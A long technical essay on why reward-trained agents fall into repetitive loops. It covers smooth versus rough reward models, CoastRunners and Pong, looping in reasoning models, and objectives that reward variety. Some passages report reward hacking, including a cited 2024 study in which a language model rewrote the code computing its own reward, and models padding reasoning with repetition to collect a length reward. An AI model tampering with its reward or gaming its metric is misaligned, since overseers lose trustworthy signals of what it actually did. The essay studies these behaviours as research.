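The two RoboReward models, trained specifically to score robots, did much better than most of the general models despite being small. Newer general models may do better than these, but size alone didn't help within the two model families that Jeung and colleagues compared.

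These figures are high partly because one bad wording out of nine is enough to count as a contradiction. They also concern changes in the wording of the goal, while the theorems on cycles concern changes in the state. The reward could be perfectly smooth in the robot's position during a training run with one fixed wording, and still change completely under another wording. The best behaviour might then be a different cycle under each wording.

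The tests on text are more relevant to a language model, because training changes its responses. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports that restyling the responses exposed more weaknesses in reward models than making controlled changes to the prompts. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a harsher test, which rewrites the words that most affect the score, keeping the meaning, until the preference flips. It attributes the flips to features that predict human preferences in the training data but break under small changes. An ordinary user would rarely produce such a rewrite by chance, but reinforcement learning could, because it also searches for whatever raises the score.

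Further training can remove some of this roughness. Wu and colleagues added a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. On a set of difficult conversations, the accuracy lost to all the alterations fell from 16.6 to 8.7 percentage points, even though the training had used only paraphrases. But accuracy on the original conversations also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Jeung and colleagues added a similar penalty while training a small model on robot recordings, and contradictions in the hardest column fell from 20% to 6%.

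Real reward models therefore seem to be smooth on a large scale and rough on a small one. This roughness doesn't make repetition unlikely, because finite deterministic environments favour loops under rough rewards too. But it does mean that smoothness explains less of any repetition we see.

### A smooth reward can have a rough value function

Even a perfectly smooth reward may be hard to maximise. Training responds to the total reward that follows from a choice, and when the dynamics are chaotic, a tiny change in the choice can change that total greatly.

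On the doubling map with reward −cos 2πx and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that starts at exactly 1/3 stays on the best cycle and earns a discounted total of 50. If it starts at a random point within a millionth of 1/3, it earns only about 8.5 on average. Its distance from the cycle doubles at every step, so after about twenty steps it is no longer near the cycle, with 82% of the total discount weight still to come.

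Each step doubles the effect of a small change in the starting point, while discounting multiplies it by γ. The slopes add up to a finite number only if 2γ is less than 1. For γ of 1/2 or more, the total reward as a function of x is an upside-down version of Karl Weierstrass's continuous curve, which has no slope at any point. Tao Wang, Sylvia Herbert and Sicun Gao showed in 2023 that the same thing can happen when total reward is plotted against the parameters of an agent's policy. The graph can be a fractal, in which case it has no reliable slope for a training method to follow.

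This is consistent with the Mañé lemma, which gives a smooth correction term V for the same map, because V depends on the steps leading up to a state, and distances halve with each step backward. The agent that writes digits has a smooth value function for the same reason. The roughness appears when the environment amplifies small errors and the agent can't correct them. Such an agent may never find the best cycle, or may fail to stay on it. A robot that can see where it is and adjust its next step is much better able to do both.

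### Does training maximise the reward?

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent's habits, but the agent need not ever want reward. In the common methods Turner has in mind, the training algorithm adjusts the network to make actions that led to high reward more likely in similar situations. If we reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin, we strengthen whatever computations led it to notice rubbish and pick it up. The robot may end up caring about rubbish, and it would have no particular reason to seize the button that delivers the reward.

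Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object, training also selects for agents that seek red objects. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans mostly pursue other things.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He argued that once an agent understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than doing the task, so training should favour that policy. He thought an agent could learn to value the task instead only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden added that they rarely do with human feedback, since an agent can nearly always earn slightly more reward by thinking about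 what the human will rate highly. Steven Byrnes took a middle position, arguing that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward, because details of the algorithm can favour a policy that earns a little less.

Later experiments partly supported both sides. In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, then gave it access to the code that computed its own reward. The model altered that code in only 45 of 32,768 trials, but they had never trained it to do so.

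The argument about cycles doesn't depend much on whether an agent wants reward. In the comments, Richard Ngo distinguishes what the training algorithm optimises from what the trained policy optimises, and only the first matters here. An agent with no concept of reward could still settle into the highest-scoring loop if training had reinforced each step of it.

Turner's point about exploration is more damaging. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy generally require the agent to keep trying every action in every state. No real agent does this, and Turner notes that one that did would soon kill itself. If an agent never tries the best cycle, training can't reinforce that cycle. Daniel Filan replied that, in a complicated environment, training should also reward the habit of trying new things, which would push agents toward the best behaviour among the states they know how to reach.

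Limited exploration makes an agent less likely to find the best cycle, but it could make the agent *more* likely to settle into a short loop. For example, a language model with a 1% chance of repeating a sentence would do so about 10,000 times in a million sentences. If those repetitions score above average, training makes them more common and then reinforces them more often. A 5,000-step cycle that earns nothing until it is complete would probably never occur, so training could not reinforce it. A trained agent might therefore end up in a short loop that is far from optimal, for reasons that have little to do with ergodic optimization.

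### Learned rewards are not generic rewards

The theorems also don't establish whether training ever produces a typical reward. An open dense set of rewards can exclude every reward that a network can produce, because even a network with a billion weights can produce only a billion-dimensional family of rewards within an infinite-dimensional space.

Learned rewards can easily produce ties. The robot models above give scores from 1 to 5, so any two behaviours that always earn a 5 are tied. Other networks flatten out near a maximum score. We can imitate this flattening on the doubling map by capping the smooth reward 1 − cos 2πx at 0.37. The capped reward is still Lipschitz, with a constant of at most 2π, but every sequence without three equal digits in a row now gets the maximum at every step. These sequences include the cycle 01, the Thue–Morse sequence (which never repeats), and random-looking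 sequences that produce up to 0.69 bits of new information per digit.

The cap makes this reward an exception to the theorems, and almost any small change to it would break the tie. A network whose output flattens out gradually, without reaching its maximum, might have a single best cycle. But the difference in reward between that cycle and the varied sequences could be too small to affect training.

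## Repetitive behaviour seen in trained agents, and its causes

Trained agents sometimes repeat the same actions in a loop. A smooth reward is only one possible cause, and a different change should stop the repetition for each cause.

| Possible cause | Change that should stop the repetition |
|---|---|
| The agent can collect the same bonus again and again | Make the bonus cancel around a loop |
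| Nothing ends the episode | Give the agent a reason or a way to stop |
| Human raters prefer familiar text | Correct the ratings for familiarity |
| The model has a habit of copying itself | Change the examples it learns from |
| The reward is smooth | Make the reward steeper and change nothing else |

### Bonuses that pay on every lap

The best-known case is an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Players earn points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time around, just as they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

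The game's designers wrote this score by hand, so no reward model was involved. The score also jumps when the boat hits a target, so it isn't smooth. A cycle can score higher than finishing the race even when the reward isn't smooth. This is expected from the result that some simple cycle is always best in a finite deterministic environment.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based. A potential-based bonus adds up to zero around any closed loop, but the boat earns points for three targets on each lap.

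Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell reported a year later that the agent learned to ride in circles near the start because it received a reward for getting closer to the goal but no penalty for moving away.

Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre the bicycle moves closer to the goal. If it rides in a circle 20 metres across, with the goal somewhere outside, each lap takes it 20 metres closer and then 20 metres further away, so each lap earns 20 points. If the agent also loses a point for every metre it moves further away, a lap earns nothing.

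Per second, the first reward is the bicycle's speed toward the goal, with negative values replaced by zero. The second is the same speed with negative values kept. Replacing negative values with zero doesn't change the steepest slope, so the two rewards are equally smooth. Smoothness therefore can't explain why only the first reward can be gained by riding in circles.

### Endless volleys in Pong

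*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports the case closest to the argument about smooth rewards. The researchers showed a rater pairs of one- to two-second video clips and fitted a reward network to the rater's choices while an agent learned to maximise the network's score. In one test, the rater was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points in the game, and the researchers collected all its comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and its volleys repeated the same sequence of events endlessly.

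Christiano and colleagues blame the timing of the comparisons. As the agent improves, it reaches situations unlike those in the early clips, so the reward model captures only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player loses nearly every point, so the early clips show many lost points and few won ones. If the reward model learned only that losing is bad, an endless volley would earn as much as a won point.

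When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training, their agent did nearly as well as one trained on the real score. Both cases used the same kind of reward network, so a difference in smoothness is unlikely to be the explanation. It remains possible because they kept adjusting a penalty on large weights as the network learned, and they didn't measure how steep either network was.

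Christiano and colleagues withheld the signal that a game had ended, which turned Pong into one continuous episode and may have helped the volleys continue. But they did this in both versions, so it can't explain why only the agent with early comparisons got stuck.

Learned rewards can also produce repetition that people want. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, land upright and repeat. Measuring only the period of the motion wouldn't distinguish this success from the failure in Pong.

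### Repeating text to collect a length reward

In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems. They rewarded correct answers more when the reasoning was short, and penalised wrong answers less when it was long, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it was stuck. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which suggests that it tried fewer approaches.

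The reward followed a cosine curve, so it varied very smoothly with length. However, it did not depend on what the text contained, so two wrong answers of the same length received the same reward whether or not they were repetitive. A jagged curve that still rose with length would also have rewarded repetition. The model probably repeated itself because that was the easiest way to produce more text.

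Yeo and colleagues then compared training with and without a penalty on repeated sequences of words. The penalty made the reasoning shorter and improved results on several tests. It worked best when applied to the repeated words rather than to the whole answer. The model also repeated itself more when its accuracy was low. This fits the explanation, because length raises the reward only for wrong answers.

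*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports the same problem in a medical reasoning model, which began to repeat phrases when its reward depended on length. The remedy was a similar penalty on repeated three-word sequences.

### Loops that need no reward

Language models can also loop without any reward. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from a high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as a loop if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) at least 20 times. The table gives the results at temperature zero, where the model always writes the most likely next token.

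| Model | Answers that loop |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of the OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with added reinforcement learning | 45% |

The Qwen and OpenThinker3 models in the table learned by imitating text from a larger teacher, so they weren't trained directly on a reward model's scores. QwQ-32B, whose developers used reinforcement learning, looped least. Reinforcement learning made almost no difference to how much the Phi-4 model looped, although that model received only a little of it.

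Pipis and colleagues think the loops come from errors in learning, and they use a small maze to show how this can happen. One path leads from the start to a junction with five branches, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, each step goes toward the goal 70% of the time and back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is easy to learn, but choosing the right branch is hard.

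A model that can't distinguish the branches splits the 70% evenly, giving each branch 14%. Going back keeps its 30%, so it is the most likely step. At temperature zero, the model goes to the junction, returns to the start and repeats this forever, even though every training example eventually reaches the goal. In general, if going back has probability p and there are n indistinguishable branches, the model gives each branch (1 − p)/n, so it loops whenever p > (1 − p)/n.

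A real network trained on this maze looped heavily and reached the goal in about 5% of runs at temperature zero, compared with 20% for a random choice of branch. With shorter branches, where the right choice was easier to learn, the loops disappeared. Most of the open models likewise looped more on harder problems.

The Phi-4 models were an exception, because they often looped *after* finding the answer. They would repeat a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" and never stop. The problem here seems to be a failure to end the response, which is more common on easy questions because the model finds the answer more often.

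A loop can also strengthen itself. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the maze network became more likely to go back the longer it had been doing so. Pipis and colleagues saw real models grow more confident in a repetition as it continued.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems designed to cause loops, such as long division and logical paradoxes. They distinguish loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Digit loops were about as common in base models, which have had no training on rewards, as in reasoning models. Qwen3-8B got into digit loops on 21% of problems as a base model and 19% as a reasoning model, but its rate of statement loops rose from 2% to 10%. Training for reasoning seems to encourage statement loops, though this comparison can't show whether the cause is the reward or the training examples of backtracking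 and checking.

Duan and colleagues found no significant relation between looping and model size, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family looped less. These results may conflict less than they seem to. In Duan and colleagues' figures, the looping total falls from 62% to 56% to 50% as the R1-Distill-Qwen models get larger, but stays near 30% for the three Qwen3 reasoning models.

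Duan and colleagues saw the entropy of the model's next-token choice fall toward zero when a loop started. The looping text closely resembles the zero-entropy cycles of ergodic optimization, but this isn't evidence that the model is maximising a smooth reward, because base models do the same thing.

### Familiar text and loss of variety

A model can also be repetitive by giving nearly the same answer every time someone asks. This differs from a loop because each answer may contain no repetition.

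Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame human raters, who systematically prefer familiar text. To see how this narrows a model's answers, suppose raters add a bonus of α ln π_ref(y) to an answer's quality q(y), where π_ref(y) is the answer's probability under the reference model. If we put that reward into the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, we get

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/τ) × exp(q(y)/τ).

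With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the exponent on π_ref is 6. If two equally good answers have probabilities of 60% and 40% under the reference model, the probability of the more familiar answer rises from 60% to about 92%.

The reward network in this calculation can predict exactly what raters prefer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and adds that more preference data doesn't remove the bias. It also reports that fine-tuned models don't always lose variety and can even be more varied than the text they should match, depending on the model and the data.

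If raters' preferences were the main cause, variety should fall mostly when training starts to use those preferences. Researchers disagree about whether it does. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which variety survived supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, and fell during direct preference optimization (DPO), where it learns from ranked pairs. After that training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness produced answers that all meant the same thing. (For a question with one true answer, that may be a good result.)

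Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, found nearly the opposite for short stories. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and measured how well a model from the other family could predict their stories. For the Zephyr family, surprise per token fell by 24.9% after supervised fine-tuning and was 24.0% below the starting level after DPO. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. Nearly all the loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which trains models by imitation. However, each family's own final model could predict the stories written after DPO even better than those written before it, so preference training may also have had some effect.

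Nik Khah and Bahreini also used the same models as judges. Training increased the judges' preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, although the data don't rule out an increase of about five points when the two stories differ most. This is some evidence that raters' taste isn't the main cause in these two model families, but they didn't test separate reward models.

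A smooth reward network can't have caused the narrowing they measured, because neither training method used one. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, and DPO trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a separate reward model.

### Agents with chaotic behaviour

If smooth rewards generally led to cycles, we would expect robots trained in simulation to settle into them. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether such agents settle down at all. They used the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, which measures how fast two nearby trajectories separate. If the trajectories start a tiny distance d₀ apart and are dₜ apart after t steps, the exponent is the long-run value of

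(1/t) × ln(dₜ/d₀).

A negative exponent means the trajectories come together again. If it is positive but the trajectories stay within a limited region, the behaviour is chaotic. For the doubling map, the exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69.

They trained agents with three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. The table gives the results for Dreamer V3 in its standard form and with an added penalty for nearby trajectories moving apart. The highest possible total reward is 1,000.

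| Task | Exponent | Exponent with penalty | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a point mass | 0.033 | −0.028 | 870 | 881 |
| Balance a pole | 0.025 | 0.023 | 979 | 971 |
| Swing a pole up | 0.015 | 0.024 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 738 | 675 |

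On the walking task, an exponent of 0.161 means a small difference doubles about every four steps. All three algorithms produced chaotic behaviour on the four walker and cheetah tasks. When the agent took no actions, the exponent was zero in every environment, so the chaos came from the trained policy acting on the environment.

On the three simpler tasks, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents while Dreamer V3 had positive ones, even though the rewards were the same. These rewards are highest when the agent holds a fixed position. SAC and TD3 agents settled down, but Dreamer V3 agents kept moving within a region of high reward. The penalty also cut the exponent on the standing task by more than half, while the total reward changed by about 1%. We therefore can't predict from the reward alone whether a trained agent will settle into a cycle.

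The result for standing is the most surprising, because standing still seems like the obvious best behaviour. The task gives full credit for any torso height above a threshold, so a swaying figure may get nearly the same reward as a still one. Similarly, cycles and random-looking sequences tied under the capped cosine reward on the doubling map.

Young and Pugeault provide good evidence that trained agents don't generally settle into exact cycles. Their results are weaker evidence against visible repetition, because a walking figure can look repetitive even if no two strides match exactly. The results also don't contradict the theorems, which concern the best possible behaviour. The standard running walker earned only 646 points, so a better gait might exist, and that gait could be periodic.

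### An experiment to isolate smoothness

None of the studies above made a reward smoother or steeper while keeping everything else the same. Christiano and colleagues came closest when they removed the penalty on large weights from their reward network, which would tend to make the learned reward steeper. They reported the effect on the agents' scores but not on repetition.

The agent that writes digits would be a good place to start, because we can calculate its best behaviour. Comparing the reward −cos 2πx with the steeper −cos(2π × 1024x) wouldn't isolate the effect of steepness, because the steeper reward is also delayed. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,024 times as large, while the range and the best cycle, 01, stay the same. But the agent's state, x, lists its latest digit first, so multiplying x by 1,024 deletes the last ten digits it wrote. The steeper reward is therefore the original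 reward given ten steps late, and either difference could make the agent learn to repeat 01 less reliably.

A better test would use many random rewards. Each could be a sum of waves with random heights and positions and frequencies up to K, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The Lipschitz constant is then at most πK, or about 3 for K = 1 and 201 for K = 64. Changing K also changes which behaviour is best, so we would need perhaps a hundred rewards at each of K = 1, 4, 16 and 64.

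For each reward, Karp's method can find a cycle close to the best one. If we keep only the first 15 digits of the state, the error in the reward is below 0.01 even for K = 64, and the calculation involves about 33,000 states.

After training, we would switch learning off and let each agent write a million digits. We would record the period of any cycle and estimate the entropy by comparing how varied the blocks of ten and eleven digits are. We should do this twice, once with the agent's usual random choices and once with only its most likely choices, because an entropy bonus could hide a cycle. We would also train a group of agents on a constant reward to measure how much repetition comes from the network and the training algorithm.

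We would also control for episode length. The limit on short-run gains means that a run of H steps can beat the best cycle by at most L/(2H) per step. Keeping this bound below 0.01 requires about 160 steps for K = 1 and about 10,000 for K = 64, so we would train agents at both lengths for every K. If steep rewards reduced repetition in the short episodes but not in the long ones, the cause would be episode length rather than a change in the best long-run behaviour.

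If smoothness matters as the theory suggests, the calculated best cycles should tend to get longer as K rises, because a long cycle is less fragile under a steep reward. The trained agents' cycles should get longer too. If the agents instead repeat short blocks at every K, even where the best cycle is long, we should look for the cause in exploration or in the network's own tendencies.

The same idea would work with a learned reward. We could repeat the Pong test using only early comparisons and limit the slope of the reward network, as Newhouse and colleagues did for language models. A tight limit may also make the network less accurate, which could cause endless volleys on its own, so we would compare only networks that predict new comparisons equally well and whose scores cover the same range. If the volleys got shorter as the network got steeper, that would be direct evidence that smoothness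 causes repetition.

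## What follows for writing and checking rewards

In a small environment, a designer can work out which cycle a reward favours before training, and then decide whether it would be acceptable for the agent to repeat that cycle forever.

### Checking for cycles before training

When the environment is finite and deterministic, Karp's method gives the best average. For chaotic maps on a continuous space, Grant approximates V, the correction term in the Mañé lemma, and uses the approximation to find a cycle.

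1. Start with V = 0 on a grid of states.
2. For each state y, find the highest value of f(x) + V(x) among the states x that lead to y. Average this with the old V(y), which makes the calculation less likely to oscillate, and subtract a constant so that the lowest value is 0.
3. Repeat until V hardly changes.
4. Pick any state and step backwards, always choosing the predecessor with the higher corrected reward, f + V − V∘T. In practice the path soon settles on a cycle.

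Under the reward −cos 2πx on the doubling map, a backward path from 0.2 goes through 0.6, 0.3, 0.65, 0.325 and 0.6625. It approaches the best cycle, which alternates between 1/3 and 2/3.

The average reward on the cycle is a lower bound on M(f). The highest corrected reward over all states is an upper bound. This holds even if V is inaccurate, because the correction cancels in every long-run average. For the reward −cos 2πx, using V = (1/3) cos 2πx gives an upper bound of 0.5, which equals M(f), and using V = 0.3 cos 2πx gives 0.504.

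On Grant's 10,000 cosine waves, where the two bounds were nearly equal, the method took 0.059 seconds per reward with a grid of 20,000 points, compared with 3.8 seconds for the exhaustive search. The two methods found the same cycle for 99.82% of the rewards. Grant reports a disagreement of 0.01% in the introduction, but the detailed results imply 0.18%. The methods disagreed close to values of θ at which the best cycle changes, and a grid of 80,000 points reduced the disagreement to 0.04%.

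A designer can compare these bounds with the average reward for the intended behaviour. If that average is 0.80 and the upper bound is 0.81, no loop can beat the intended behaviour by more than 0.01 per step. If the method finds a loop that averages 0.95, the reward needs changing.

The method doesn't scale to large state spaces, because keeping the same grid spacing in ten dimensions would take about 10⁴³ points. Grant adds that if the dynamics squeeze states together in some directions, V may not exist or may be too rough to approximate on a grid.

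For such systems, Grant records a long run and looks for stretches that nearly return to their starting state. Each stretch's score is its average reward minus a penalty proportional to L × gap / n, where the gap is the distance between its starting and ending states and n is its number of steps. If the system is uniformly hyperbolic and the penalty is large enough, some true cycle near the stretch has an average reward at least as high as this score. On a chaotic map with two variables, the method found the same period as an exhaustive search for 70% of rewards with 100,000 recorded steps, and for 89% with 500,000.

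This version needs only a recording and the reward, so we could try it on the logs of a trained agent. It would miss any loop that the agent never came near. The penalty would also be too large for the score to be useful if the reward model were very steep.

### Why shaping leaves the loop in place

Suppose the check finds that the household robot earns 2 points for moving its cup from shelf A to shelf B and nothing for moving it back. Potential-based shaping without discounting can't remove this loop, because it subtracts on the way back whatever it adds on the way from A to B, so each round trip still earns 2 points.

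To remove the incentive to loop, the designer has to change the total reward for a lap. Subtracting 1.5 points for every move would turn a lap's gain of 2 points into a loss of 1, but it would also discourage useful moves worth less than 1.5 points. Rewarding each cup only once a day would be more precise, though the state would have to include which cups the robot has already put away.

### Making the reward rougher

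Making the reward rougher, which means raising L, may do little to discourage short cycles. On the doubling map, if an orbit returns to within δ of its start after p steps, closing it into a cycle lowers the reward by at most Lδ/p per step. With L = 6, δ = 0.01 and p = 50, the loss is at most 0.0012. L would have to be 500 for this limit to reach 0.1, and even then closing the loop might not lower the reward at all.

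A less smooth reward model could also make much larger errors. Suppose the designer's intended reward has Lipschitz constant 6, and the model is exactly right at a labelled example. At a state 0.01 away, the model can be wrong by at most 0.12 points if its own Lipschitz constant is 6, but by up to 5.06 points if it is 500. Training steers the agent towards states that the model scores too highly, so making the model less smooth seems a poor trade, especially as the best behaviour in a finite deterministic environment would still be a cycle.

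A steep reward makes sense where the designer wants a sharp boundary, such as between touching a hot stove and stopping a centimetre away.

### Rewarding a set of acceptable behaviours

A designer who wants open-ended behaviour can reward closeness to a set of acceptable behaviours, so that every behaviour in the set gets the same, best score. Suppose an agent plays the notes A, B and C, and the only rule is not to play the same note twice in a row. It gets 0 for each step that follows the rule and −1 for each that breaks it. Any melody that follows the rule is optimal, including one that chooses at random between the two permitted notes at each step.

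But a small error in the reward can break the tie. The table shows what happens if the reward model gives 0.01 too much whenever C follows B.

| Behaviour | Share of steps from B to C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat BC | 1/2 | 0.0050 |
| Repeat ABC | 1/3 | 0.0033 |
| Choose at random between permitted notes | 1/6 | 0.0017 |

The agent now does best by repeating two notes forever. A smaller error would weaken the incentive to do this but wouldn't change which behaviour is best.

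Rounding scores to the nearest 0.1 would restore the tie. However, if a correct score lay just below a rounding threshold, rounding could turn the same small error into an error of 0.1. The designer could instead add an entropy bonus that outweighs the error. At a temperature of 0.02, choosing at random earns a bonus of about 0.014 per step, more than the loop's lead of 0.0033. To set the temperature, the designer needs a rough idea of how large the errors are, and too high a temperature would lead the agent to break the rule.

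### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

An exact tie is impossible for some sets of acceptable behaviours. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that no *Markov* reward can express certain tasks. A Markov reward depends only on the current step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state), not on earlier history.

In one of their examples, an agent passes through two states and chooses between two actions in each. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so two policies are acceptable. If a reward makes both policies optimal, both actions are optimal in both states. The agent could then do equally well by using the same action twice, which the task forbids. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid is another task that no Markov reward can express if the state is only the agent's position. If the state also includes the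 last direction, the designer can subtract a point for each change of direction.

Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, in which every acceptable policy must score higher than every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies need not tie. Suppose that, in the example with two states, the only unacceptable policy is to use the second action both times. Giving the second action a slightly lower reward than the first in each state meets the weaker requirement. But an agent that maximises this reward will always use the first action, so we would see only one of the three acceptable policies.

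"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable Markov reward or shows that none exists. The algorithm compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it by one action, and uses linear programming to look for a reward that ranks them correctly. It requires a finite, fully known environment and a fixed discount factor. A reward designed for one environment may also fail in another, and sometimes no single reward works in two environments even though each has a suitable reward of its own.

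*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) considers further tasks of this kind, including multi-objective and risk-sensitive ones.

### Paying for time in every room

A designer can also ask for variety directly, by scoring how the agent divides its time. Suppose a robot can move freely between three rooms worth 1, 0.9 and 0.9 points per step. To maximise its average reward, it stays in the first room for ever. Now let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the shares of time it spends in the rooms, and maximise

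ln d₁ + 0.9 ln d₂ + 0.9 ln d₃.

Spending slightly more time in a room raises this score at a rate equal to the room's value divided by its current share of the time. At the optimum, the rates for all three rooms are equal, because otherwise the robot could raise the score by shifting time from one room to another. The shares are therefore proportional to the values, which gives 36%, 32% and 32%.

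This objective is concave in the shares, so extra time in a room brings diminishing returns. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Hazan, Kakade and colleagues, 2018) shows how to maximise such objectives using ordinary reinforcement learning. The method measures the current shares and sets each state's reward to the rate at which more time there would raise the objective. It then trains a policy on those rewards, adds that policy to a mixture of earlier ones, and repeats. If the robot currently spends 80%, 10% and 10% of its time in the three rooms, the rewards become 1.25, 9 and 9, so the next policy will favour the second or third room.

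The reward has to keep changing during training. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that for some of these objectives, no fixed reward has the same optimal behaviour. Any fixed reward has at least one optimal policy without random choices, while the objective may require randomness. In the three-room example, the rates at the best shares are all 2.8, so if we froze the reward at those values, standing still in any room would be optimal.

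The variety may also appear only across runs. Hazan and colleagues' final agent picks one policy from the mixture at the start of a run and keeps it throughout. Each policy could send the robot to one room and leave it standing there. The shares would then be right over a thousand runs, but a single run would not show the variety.

*The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes a similar problem, in which an agent starts between two rooms and has just enough time to explore both. Without memory, its best policy is to choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. With even odds, half of its runs miss one room entirely. An agent that remembers where it has been can cover both rooms in every run, but finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard in general.

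One way to give the agent memory is to treat its whole history as the state. Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the run. With three rooms and 20 steps, there are about 3.5 billion histories. But if the objective depends only on visit shares, the state needs to include only the current room and the number of visits to each room, which reduces the number of states to a few thousand.

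Another approach is to look for one policy that spreads its visits evenly over a long run. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, do this with an average-reward method that computes its reward from the visit shares, but they tested it only in deterministic grid worlds. Most theory for concave objectives covers small environments. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the guarantees to larger ones if the designer already knows a small set of features that describes how the environment changes. Even their more efficient algorithm needs roughly four times as many runs to halve the error.

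Scoring visit shares encourages coverage but doesn't prevent repetition, because an agent can get the shares right within a run by repeating a cycle. For example, a robot maximises the logarithmic objective exactly if it repeatedly spends 10 steps in the first room, 9 in the second and 9 in the third.

### Rewards that depend on the past

A reward can be lower for the hundredth lap than for the first only if it depends on information about the past. Human raters who provide the scores need that information too. In the Pong experiment, the clips lasted only one or two seconds, so a rater could not tell how long a volley had gone on.

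Designers often reward an agent according to the time since it last visited a place, but this can fail to encourage frequent visits. Suppose that, on entering a room, a robot earns one point for every step since its last visit there. Its points for that room then add up to the number of steps from the start of the run to its latest visit, so over a long run it earns almost the same total whether it visits every 3 steps or every 300.

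Paying the square root of the waiting time gives an incentive to return sooner. With three equally valuable rooms, the averages are as follows.

| Behaviour | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Stay in one room | 1.00 |
| Alternate between two rooms | 1.41 |
| Choose a room at random at each step | 1.62 |
| Visit all three rooms in a fixed order | 1.73 |

The fixed order is best because the square root has diminishing returns, so equal waits give more reward than a mix of short and long ones. The reward stops the robot from staying in one room, but the robot then repeats a longer loop.

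More generally, if we add the waiting times to the state and cap them, a finite deterministic environment remains finite and deterministic, so some simple cycle is still best. Mallya, Sinha and Vachhani (2025) prove in *$\epsilon$-Optimal Multi-Agent Patrol using Recurrent Strategy* that, for teams of patrolling robots and a broad class of objectives based on time since the last visit, some repeating patrol comes as close to optimal as one likes. According to *Non-Stationary Bandits under Recharging Payoffs* (2022), Simchi-Levi and colleagues showed that purely periodic schedules come close to the best possible reward when actions' rewards recover with time and the agent can take many actions at once.

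### When repetition is the goal

Sometimes the designer wants a loop. A walking robot should repeat its stride, and penalising the repetition could make it stumble. Duan and Bullo (2020) write in *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* that, for a single patrolling robot, repeating the shortest closed route through all locations minimises the longest time that any location goes unvisited. Regularity can also help within a route. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) shows that if a patroller searches a location several times per round, dividing the search time equally between the visits can shorten the expected time to detect an attacker.

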